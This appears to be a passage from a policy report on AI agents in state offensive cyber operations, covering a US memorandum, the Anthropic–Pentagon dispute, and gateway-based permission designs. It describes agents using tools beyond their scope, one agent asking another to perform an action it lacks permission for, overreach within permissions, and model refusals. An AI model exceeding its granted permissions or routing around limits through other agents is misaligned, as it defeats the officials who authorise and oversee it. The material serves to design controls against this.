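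### Which groups count as criminals

The programme may target only groups that are neither "an institutional part of a foreign government" nor "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. Officials must assume that a group meets this test unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the memorandum's definition is broad enough to include criminals whom a government supports. A gang that works part-time for an intelligence service, for example, isn't "wholly operated" by it. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore seems to misread the memorandum when it describes it as forbidding action against state-associated groups.

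This will matter most in Russia. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) gives the example of Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp crime group. According to the US Treasury, he worked for Russia's security service, the FSB, while his organisation carried out attacks for money. Under the memorandum's wording, Evil Corp would probably be a permitted target.

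The presumption has a sensible purpose. CSIS says that working out a group's ties to a state can take months, by which time the chance to act may have gone. Michael Daniel, Obama's White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that the ambiguity could even help Washington, because Moscow would have to either admit a relationship with the group or let it take the damage. But he also warned of much greater consequences if a company hit Russian intelligence officers by mistake. Because the presumption favours acting in doubtful cases, two officials in domestic departments can approve operations that could turn into a dispute with a nuclear power. The memorandum requires deconfliction, a check that one agency's operation does not interfere with another's. The State Department takes part, so diplomats have a chance to object, but the public text doesn't give them a veto.

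### Whether the programme has started

The executive directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish operating procedures. There is no public sign that the procedures came out on time. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was moving to staff the programme's leadership and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies. Because the directors have to write the procedures and the programme was still filling its top posts, the procedures were probably unfinished.

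The directors may approve an operation only if it complies with the procedures, so the delay leaves them legally unable to approve any. Once the procedures exist, the public may see only part of them, because the workflow and the rules for choosing targets must follow a classified annex.

### Objections and replies

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, argues that the memorandum creates no new legal powers because a president can delegate only those the government already has. In a panel discussion described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), he pointed out that a president cannot override statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised computer access a crime.

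The drafters seem to have known this. The Act exempts the "investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of law enforcement agencies, and the memorandum describes the programme in almost the same words. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), also presents the operations as federal law enforcement work. That answers part of the objection, but the exemption covers only activity that is "lawfully authorized", so the authority still has to come from some other law. CSIS notes that US offensive operations have traditionally relied on either military or intelligence powers. Neither department has military powers, and only parts of each, such as the FBI, have intelligence powers. A court order might be enough for a server that holds evidence of a particular crime, but it is harder to see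 what would authorise destroying a foreign network that no prosecutor is investigating.

Other objections concern what companies may decide for themselves. US policy reserves "inherently governmental" functions for officials. *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, a March 2026 briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that agencies have interpreted this cautiously and kept contractors' roles narrow in operations that could have real-world effects. The memorandum's supporters can reply that contractors have sold tools and access to the government for years, and that officials approve every operation under the memorandum. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology still considers it a departure to tell companies to carry out the operations themselves.

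Bailey told the panel that companies have protection only if they follow the government's directions with no discretion. If that is right, companies that use AI agents have a problem, because no official will have directed most of an agent's steps. If an agent did damage on its way to a server, the company would have to show that it was following directions at the time, even though the directions covered only the final target. A list of approved networks would therefore protect the company as well as bystanders.

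Lawyers disagree about how much protection even a compliant company has. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) reads the memorandum as purporting to give companies immunity from federal prosecution, while leaving them open to civil claims for collateral damage and to retaliation by the criminals. Bailey's more cautious view fits the text better. Under its last clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company would need to get any promise of protection into its contract. Even in a contract, according to WilmerHale, agencies generally cannot agree to cover a contractor's losses without a ceiling, because that might commit money that Congress has not approved. There is an exception for "unusually hazardous" risks, but it is unclear how this applies to cyber operations. No US official can promise protection from prosecution in a country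 where the servers are located.

Bailey (2026) predicts in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives of companies big enough to make a difference are unlikely to accept these risks. CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection for a year and then review it. That would probably attract more companies, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to be careful when everyone has the least experience.

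Critics also raised concerns beyond liability. Jason Kikta, another panellist, called it "farcical" to suppose that private firms could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency. Bailey noted that the memorandum does not clearly limit what counts as a crime, and he could not rule out surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence US politics. Leiserson worried that deconfliction uses up the time that hiring companies was meant to save. He wanted more operations, but he did not want a company to blunder into a criminal group just before prosecutors charge its members.

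The programme also has defenders. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, calls it controversial but "surprisingly measured", and CSIS supports a cautious start, perhaps with the seizure of criminals' cryptocurrency. The requirement for written approval of each package justifies some of that praise, because it is stricter than the publicly known rules for many military operations. The programme is weaker on accountability after approval. Defense One reports that there is no public rule on who is accountable if a company follows an approved plan and the intelligence behind it was wrong.

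### The clinic's records under the memorandum

Suppose that the state in the ransomware case is the United States, that a company in the programme runs the 50 agents, and that the directors have approved a package naming the 40 servers. An agent then finds the patient records. What happens to the approval depends on facts that the agent may not have:

| What turns out to be true | What the company must do | What happens to the approval |
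|---|---|---|
| The clinic is American, or a US person controls the server | Cease, limit the data it keeps, notify | The operation has exceeded its limits and must stop. |
| The clinic is foreign, and a shutdown may well kill or seriously injure patients | Notify | The directors had no power to approve this outcome, but there is no express duty to stop. |
| The clinic is foreign, and a shutdown would cause disruption but probably no injury | Nothing specific | It stands, unless the package contained a relevant condition. |

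The middle row is the hardest. The better view is that the approval never covered a shutdown likely to kill someone, because the directors cannot pass on a power that the president withheld from them. On that view, the company must leave the server running even though no clause tells it to. One could also argue that the approval remains valid until a director withdraws it, so the company may carry on after sending its notice. A company facing a 72-hour deadline has an incentive to prefer this second reading, so the procedures should state explicitly that the approval does not cover such a shutdown.

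The limit on Critical Outcomes does not prevent the company from copying patient records, because copying a diagnosis is unlikely to injure anyone. The company has a duty to limit what it keeps only if the operation has exceeded its approval, and this server was on the list. A company could therefore take the records of every foreign patient and stay within the published rules. The memorandum introduces its examples of excess with "such as", so the procedures could add the data of uninvolved foreigners, but all the examples it gives are American.

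The duties begin when a company "discovers" something or develops a "reasonable belief", but it is unclear whether the company discovers something when its agent reads it or only when an employee does. If an agent reads the records at three in the morning and no employee checks its log until nine, the server may have been off for six hours by then. A director could settle this in the written approval by treating anything an agent reads as known to the company from that moment. Companies would dislike the rule, but it would give them a strong reason to have agents report such finds immediately.

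The clinic does not affect the approval for the other 39 servers, although a sensible director would ask why nobody had known about it and whether the same intelligence had other gaps.

### Approval in Japan and Britain

Japan passed its active cyber defence law in May 2025. The law lets police and, on the prime minister's order, the Self-Defence Forces enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. An independent commission must normally approve the action beforehand. In an emergency, the authorities can act first and notify the commission afterwards. For servers abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister.

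Japan involves an outside commission in approving operations, whereas the American programme leaves approval to two officials of the departments that run them. The US memorandum requires any necessary court authorisation in advance, but in practice that will mostly protect Americans. The Japanese commission would probably have known no more about the clinic than anyone else, but it would have had to ask what was on the servers, and its members would have had no operation of their own to protect. The Japanese power is also narrower. It is meant for urgent cases in which leaving a server alone risks serious harm, so it would not easily cover copying everything a criminal group owns.

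Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the military and the intelligence agencies, published principles in 2023 that require its operations to be accountable, precise and calibrated. Planners must therefore assess the likely effects and the risk of escalation. Ministers approve operations under existing intelligence law, and for some kinds of warrant a senior judge must also approve the minister's decision. The principles would favour leaving the clinic's server alone, since shutting it down would be neither precise nor well calibrated. But the principles are general, and the Force doesn't publish how it applied them to particular operations, so outsiders cannot tell how often an operation has been stopped because of them.

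### Can an agent hold authority, or only exercise it?

In all these systems the authority belongs to people and organisations. When an AI agent shuts down a server, it uses a power that somebody else has. Many officials and lawyers take this for granted, but it rests on an argument that somebody could dispute:

1. Anyone who holds delegated authority owes the principal an account of how they used it, and stands to lose something if the account is bad.
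2. An AI agent owes no such account and has nothing to lose.
3. So an AI agent cannot hold delegated authority.
4. It is possible to exercise a power that someone else holds.
5. So when an agent acts within its mandate, it exercises authority that a person or organisation still holds.

The first premise is plausible for delegated power, because the branch manager can lose her job and a company in the American programme can lose its contract and its bond.

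The second premise is true today, but only because of current law. An agent can produce an explanation of what it did, and an operator can shut it down or retrain it, but these are ways of inspecting and repairing a system. The agent has no office, contract or money that anyone could take away. A company can hold authority, even though it isn't human, because the law lets it sign contracts and own property. A legislature could give AI agents similar legal powers, so "never" is too strong. Doing so would probably be a bad idea, since officials could then blame an entity that feels no loss.

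The fourth premise has a long history. In 1943 an English court heard a challenge from Carltona, a food company, to the government's requisition of its factory. An official had made the decision, although the law gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. The court held that officials may act in a minister's name and that the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. That arrangement relied on ministers being able to choose suitable officials and discipline them, and it is harder to say that a minister could do the same with 50 copies of a language model.

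Governments could also use this conclusion to avoid responsibility. In 2018 an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to excuse a taxpayer from paying interest. The majority found that the tax office had not decided to excuse him, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. After a cyber operation, a government could similarly argue that no one had decided to shut down a clinic. To prevent this, the mandate should name the person whose authority the agents are using, and treat whatever the agents do with it as that person's act.

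The main objection is that broad mandates make the distinction between holding authority and exercising it meaningless. An official might sign a mandate to "stop this ransomware group" within a year, with no other limits. Agents would then choose the servers, countries and methods, and decide what to delete. The official would hold the authority and the agents would only exercise it, but the agents would make every decision that affected anyone.

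This objection succeeds against one use of the distinction. Officials often say that humans retain authority, and listeners take this to mean that humans make the decisions, but humans can retain authority without making them. The distinction still identifies who can withdraw the power and who has to explain its use, which is of some value to a victim. It doesn't show how much a human decided, which depends on which of the five decisions (target, method, timing, effect and stopping) the mandate settled in advance.

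Requiring mandates to be specific would help, though such rules tend to weaken. The US Supreme Court requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power to an agency, but it has struck down laws for lacking one only in 1935. Requiring written approval of every package is a firmer rule, but it has a loophole, because the August memorandum sets no public limit on the size of a package. The directors could approve 40 named servers in one package, or every server that a group might use in the next year.

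## How AI suppliers shape what a state's agents may do

Even with official approval, a state's agents that run on a commercial model are subject to limits set by the company that built it. The company can set these limits through how it trains the model, its terms of use, its monitoring of customers, and its ability to withdraw access.

### Which limits survive inside a classified network

Training shapes how a model responds, including which requests it refuses. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Terms of use are promises the customer makes in a contract, and they don't physically prevent any action. Suppliers monitor customers' requests with software that can sometimes intervene. They can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it banned the Chinese group's accounts in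 2025.

All four work when the model runs on servers that the supplier controls. The supplier can also weaken the model without telling the user at the time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its policy provided for silently limiting the model's use for some AI research, by methods such as modifying the user's prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the release.

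A supplier loses most of this control when a government runs its own copy of the model on a classified network. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one such arrangement. It concerns Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic makes for national security customers, and neither side disputed these facts:

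| Means | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes every response | Still shapes every response |
| Terms of use | Full usage policy | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Withdrawing access | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed copy |

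Anthropic could still decline to supply the next model, but that would take months to have any effect. Training is therefore the only one of the four that affects each step an agent takes. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before they approve it, so they can find many of its refusals in advance. However, no set of test prompts covers every situation an agent might encounter. Other suppliers may keep more control, for example by hosting a classified deployment in their own cloud.

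### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as deals to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

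In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was about who decides how Claude may be used, since the Pentagon planned neither use.

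On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company is a danger and using the Act implies that it is indispensable.

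Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Formal notice followed in early March.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the memo justifying the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and accused it of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably see such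 a call as asking a company for permission.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified network late on 27 February, within hours of the ban. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. These principles resemble the limits that Anthropic had just lost its contract over.

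A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that Altman said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) notes that critics doubt whether the limits hold under existing law. The word "intentionally" gives some support to their doubt, because an agent that sweeps up Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target might not breach the clause.

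Documents that came out in September concern training more directly. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a Pentagon request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the wording came from an early draft and that the company had rejected it. A Chinese account of the story, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), adds that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon now says that no current contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Whether or not OpenAI agreed to it, the request shows that the Pentagon wanted the model itself to refuse less often, as well as looser terms of use.

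### How the matter stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was arguing instead that it could not trust the company.

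On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also took seriously the risk that "overly constrained" models would shut down and cause operations to fail.

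The rulings rest on different laws, but the two fears about Claude also differ. The record in San Francisco rules out the fear that Anthropic could interfere with a copy already in use. It does less to rule out the fear that Anthropic could train new refusals into a future model, which is technically possible. The silent limits on Fable 5 show that a supplier may consider something similar, although Anthropic adopted them after the designation and for a commercial product. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model for the Pentagon.

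On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work, but the wider bans are blocked. Anthropic might not regain the military's business even if it wins. In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had already moved to other models.

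### More suppliers, and the reports about Mythos

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael also said the Pentagon had been mistaken to rely on a single model, whichever company made the model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Just Security describes these agreements as opening the way for the companies' technology to run on classified systems, up to those that handle top secret information. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace one that refuses to allow a particular use, so each company has less leverage.

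The National Security Agency seems to have kept working with Anthropic. Judge Lin cited news reports that the agency began deploying the company's Mythos model in the spring, and the June reports described offensive operations. If they are accurate, Anthropic did not cross either of its own lines, because its objections never covered foreign hacking. But the agency is part of the Defense Department, which had told a court that it could not trust this supplier. The government could reasonably reply that an agency may distrust a company and still want its best tool, but that position makes a fear of sabotage harder to believe. The public accounts don't establish what the model did or how many decisions it made.

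### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument is that voters can remove a government and courts and legislators can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A supplier also knows little about a secret operation and may misjudge it. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan properly if a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

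Roberto Baldoni, who founded Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, argues in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA that companies should have a limited role. Governments would set thresholds in advance, and companies could suspend or isolate any agent they hosted that crossed one. Public authorities would be responsible for anything beyond these narrow, reversible steps. Baldoni recognises that this works only if governments have enough technical skill to judge what companies tell them.

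Anthropic's Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave and fail, and did not second-guess its military expertise. This argument is persuasive on autonomous weapons, where the issue is reliability, but less so on surveillance, because the objection there is largely about law and values, on which an AI company has no special authority.

The argument that suppliers' limits matter because the law sets so few is stronger, particularly for cyber operations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber operations, and the August memorandum on private companies would let officials approve serious economic damage to bystanders. When the law forbids so little, a promise to stick to "all lawful uses" adds almost no restraint, and a supplier's refusal may be the only outside objection before an operation.

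Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The two sides disagree about how far a company can keep conditions on a model it has sold, and whether the government may punish a refusal by doing more than buying elsewhere. Anthropic has the better argument on punishment, because few companies will refuse a contract if refusing can end their dealings with every military contractor. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes US companies to penalties for refusing Pentagon demands.

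The effect of a supplier's conditions depends largely on when the state learns of them. A state can plan around a limit in a signed contract, or buy a different model, but it has no chance to prepare if it first learns of the limit when an agent refuses a task inside a foreign network.

A supplier's refusal is also a weak check when competitors are willing to take the work. OpenAI's agreement came within hours of the ban on Anthropic, so the Pentagon lost little by insisting. But the public dispute may have helped OpenAI get its surveillance clause, in which case Anthropic's refusal had some effect even though the company lost the work.

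### Should the model refuse at the clinic's server?

Anthropic's two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, would not protect the clinic in the ransomware case. Shutting down a criminal group's server falls under neither, and Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations. If the agents ran on a classified network, Anthropic could not see what they found or stop them, so only the model's training could protect the clinic.

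One view is that elected governments should set the limits, so the model should do what the mandate permits. Officials approved the operation and have to answer for it, whereas a model trained to refuse would be applying a company's judgement to a situation the company had never examined. Criminals could also exploit a predictable refusal by keeping medical files on their servers so that the model would not act against them.

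On the other view, the officials approved the shutdown without knowing about the patients, but the agent has learned of them from the records. The law may well permit the shutdown even if it disrupts their treatment. If the agent carries on, no one will have another chance to object.

Both views can support a model that stops, reports the records and waits. This takes no power away from the state, because it returns the decision to an official who now knows what is on the server. The case is harder if that official confirms the shutdown. If the shutdown would probably kill patients, the model should still refuse, and under the American memorandum the directors could not have approved that outcome. If it would only cause disruption, the official's decision should stand. A human operator could carry out the shutdown even if the model refused, so the supplier would not have a full veto.

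If a contract demanded minimal refusals and the buyer counted every pause as a refusal, the supplier would have a reason to train the model not to pause. A better contract would list the situations in which the model must stop and ask, and the state would test the model in those situations before deployment.

### States that depend on foreign models

A state that runs its agents on another country's models also depends on that country's government. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It said the government had given no specific details of its security concern, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026).

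The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #173* that the administration blamed a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) that it had heard about from Amazon. Company staff flew to Washington for talks. A report quoted by Willison suggested that access might depend on a change in Anthropic's attitude as much as on a technical fix. The order was still in force when Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote their analysis of Europe's position, published on 6 July. The shutdown had ended by November, when thezvi was reviewing a public successor, Fable 5.2. The terms on which foreign users regained access are less clear.

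Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe relies on American models whose safeguards and availability it cannot control. The US government can press a supplier to loosen its limits, as it did with Anthropic in February, or cut off access, as it did in June. They conclude that European governments cannot rely on a supplier's safeguards in place of their own. They want governments to restrict what agents may do, log their actions, and keep the ability to suspend them. The EU's AI Act excludes military agents, so it won't require these measures for them.

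They also recommend that Europe invest in defence and recovery instead of trying to match American or Chinese offensive power. A draft EU law from June 2026 names cybersecurity as a priority for frontier AI projects, but they expect its adoption and implementation to take years.

A state's exposure depends on how it gets the model. Suppose a European state ran the ransomware operation on a model hosted by an American company, and an order like June's arrived in the thirtieth hour. The agents would stop, perhaps after copying data from 25 servers but shutting down only ten of them. Staff would have to finish the rest by hand or abandon it. If the state had its own deployed copy, as the Pentagon does, the agents could carry on, though an American company would probably need the US government's consent to provide one.

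Michael's remedy of using several suppliers helps if one company refuses, but not if a US order covers all the American suppliers. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the June events as speeding up efforts by states and businesses to secure their own access to AI. A model with public weights, running on the state's own machines, would keep working whatever the US government or the developer decided. But the developer would still have chosen its training, so the state would need to test what the model does when it opens a file of patient records.

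## Turning an approval into enforceable limits on an agent

Tests on sample patient files can show how a model usually behaves. An official who approves an operation on 40 servers and no others needs firmer assurance that the agent will stay within them. That is possible only if software outside the model's control enforces some of the limits.

### Instructions and permissions

An *instruction* is text meant to guide the model's behavior, while a *permission* is something the agent needs before it can act. "Only enter servers on the list" is an instruction if it appears in the agent's prompt. The state can turn it into a permission by routing everything the agent does through a gateway, a separate program that forwards only requests to servers on the list.

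A model can misread an instruction or lose track of it after many steps, and an attacker can persuade the model to ignore it. The cover story that the operators gave Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign would not have changed a gateway's list of permitted actions. Models also overstep without any attacker. Microsoft researchers Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* that agents on a large cloud network regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated abilities they did not have. The researchers concluded that a gateway must refuse anything no rule expressly permits.

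Instructions are still useful for limits a gateway can't test, such as "avoid harm to bystanders". But an official should rely on them only as far as she trusts the model to follow them.

Every action must also pass through the gateway. This is feasible when the agent runs on the state's own machines and sends commands abroad from there. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent inside a network with no outside connection would have to run its gateway locally, on a machine that the adversary owns and can tamper with.

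### From the mandate to rules

Somebody has to translate each part of the mandate into a test that software can run on a proposed action. The gateway therefore needs every request in a fixed form that gives the operation, the system and the settings. In the ransomware case, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Rule in the gateway | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The system is one of the 40 listed servers, or on an approved route to one | Whether an address still belongs to the group |
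| Effects | The agent may copy data and shut a server down, but not delete or alter anything | What else stops working when the server does |
| Duration | The request arrives within the 72 hours | Whether to finish a copy that is half done at the deadline |
| Reversibility | Copying can go ahead, but a shutdown needs an officer's approval | Whether the owner could in practice restart the server |
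| Conditions | Signs of a third party's data suspend all action on that server and alert an officer | What counts as a sign |

The translator adds the reversibility rule and has to decide which of the permitted effects are too serious to leave to the agent. These effects are easy to misjudge. An engineer might class copying as harmless because it leaves the server running, but nobody can undo the exposure of a patient's diagnosis.

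Targets are the easiest part of an approval to enforce. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for agents, notes that limiting which resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do. A list of 40 addresses is short and exact, whereas many different commands can stop a server, and some have other effects too. A cautious person translating the approval into limits would give the agent one tested shutdown function instead of a free choice of commands. The agent would then fail on any server where that function didn't work, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

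The lawyers and officials who approve a mandate will rarely be able to read the code that enforces it. They could instead agree on sample requests and the correct response to each: copying from server 12 in hour 10 is allowed, the same request in hour 73 is refused, and a request to shut down server 12 is held for an officer to decide. If the gateway responds differently to any of them, the code does not match the mandate.

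### Why permissions can only shrink

Fifty agents need coordination, so suppose that one more agent divides the work among them. The coordinating agent is the parent, and the 50 are its sub-agents. A sub-agent's permissions are the intersection of what its parent holds and what its parent passes on:

*sub-agent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ permissions passed on*

The coordinator has permission to carry out both effects on servers 1 to 40 for the full 72 hours. It gives one sub-agent permission to copy from server 12 during the first 24 hours. The sub-agent receives exactly that permission, because the coordinator's own permissions cover all of it. Forty sub-agents might receive one server each, while the other ten sort the copied data and have no permission to access any server.

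The same rule applies if a sub-agent delegates in turn. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves that the last set of permissions in a chain of any length lies inside the first, because each set lies inside the one before it. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, also requires that a human user, rather than an agent, start each chain.

Suppose the sub-agent on server 12 finds login details for a 41st server, where the group seems to keep its backups. The sub-agent may well be able to get in, but it has no permission to. The coordinator can't authorize it or a new sub-agent to enter, because the coordinator has no permission for server 41 either, and an intersection contains only what is in both sets. The agents can only report the find, and whoever approved the mandate, or somebody above them, has to decide whether to extend it. The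 group may move its backups in the meantime, but the rule imposes this delay however good the reason for entering server 41.

Designers disagree about what should happen when a coordinator asks for too much, for example by trying to pass on servers 12 and 41 together:

- In *Bounded Agents* (2026), infrastructure outside the agent computes the overlap, so the sub-agent would simply receive server 12.
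- In *DelegateGuard* (2026), software refuses the whole grant. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises contracts tries to let a helper send text to an outside address that it cannot use itself, and the refusal comes before the helper starts work.
- In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a request to widen authority is malformed, like a cheque without an amount, so there is nothing for a policy to approve.

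Refusal seems the better choice for a state operation. A coordinator that tries to grant access to a server outside its own authority may be faulty or under someone else's influence, and a refusal makes that hard to overlook.

The rule also protects only the limits contained in the permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that context can be lost at each step, for example when a coordinator gives a sub-agent only part of the task description. In the ransomware case, the coordinator might write "copy server 12, then shut it down" and omit the condition about third parties. The sub-agent would never learn of the condition if it existed only as an instruction, but the gateway would still apply it if it were attached to the permission. The survey finds that the early proposals agree on narrowing permissions at each step, but describes this as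 an intuition shared by a few sources, not yet a consensus.

### What the chain rule misses

The intersection limits which actions each agent may take, but not how many actions all of them take together. Fifty sub-agents could each stay within their permissions and together overload a hosting company that serves thousands of uninvolved customers. *Bounded Agents* therefore adds budgets for the whole chain, including ceilings on total damage and on the number of irreversible effects. Software outside the agents tracks these totals, and each ceiling can only fall as authority passes down the chain. In the ransomware case, the mandate might allow 40 shutdowns in total and no more than five in any hour, so that somebody would notice a mistake before it spread to every server.

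Agents can also get around their limits by asking each other for help. A sub-agent that is only allowed to copy could ask another agent to shut down server 12. If the second agent has permission to do so, the gateway receives a valid request from an authorised agent. Malik and colleagues list this as a problem they have not fully solved, because their rules apply to each agent separately.

The biggest gap is overreach within the permissions, where every rule allows an action that the approving official would have forbidden, as with the clinic's server, which is on the list. Suppose the 50 sub-agents take 20,000 actions in total, a light workload of about one action per agent every 11 minutes, and each action has a 0.1 percent chance of an overreach that the rules miss. The expected number of overreaches is 20,000 × 0.001 = 20. If the errors are independent, the chance of no overreaches during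 the operation is about two in a billion. The rate would have to be under one in 20,000 for the expected number to fall below one.

The 0.1 percent is an illustrative assumption. Real errors would probably not be independent, because fifty copies of one model under one set of rules will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. The average would still be 20, but an operation might have no overreaches or 200 of the same kind.

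Most of the 20 wrongful actions would probably be minor, such as copying a folder that belonged to somebody else. Only 40 of the actions are shutdowns, so the same rate would give an expected 0.04 wrongful shutdowns. But the clinic's server is one of those 40, which makes the rate for shutdowns 2.5 percent. The rate is higher because the error lay in the intelligence behind the list, and an agent that followed the list perfectly would repeat it. An official can't rely on an average rate for the actions that matter most, so a person should check each shutdown.

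### Three independent checks

Several groups have published designs that try to catch overreach within an agent's permissions. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, start from the observation that existing systems establish who an agent is and what it may access, but not whether a particular action should happen now. Their framework, AgentBound, puts each proposed action through three checks:

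- *Delegated authorisation* asks whether the agent has permission for this kind of action on this system.
- The *behavioural constitution*, a set of rules that the agent's owner has signed, asks whether the owner would want the action in these circumstances.
- The *site action contract* describes what the action does to the target system, including whether anyone can reverse it.

Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies. In the paper's example, an advertising agent seeks to launch a campaign. Its authorisation permits this, but the constitution requires review, so the launch waits for a human. Human approval can satisfy a review but can't overturn a denial by the authorisation check. A night-shift officer could therefore approve the shutdown of a listed server but could not add server 41 to the list, as the chain of approval requires. AgentBound also issues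 a signed receipt for each decision, recording the versions of the rules that applied.

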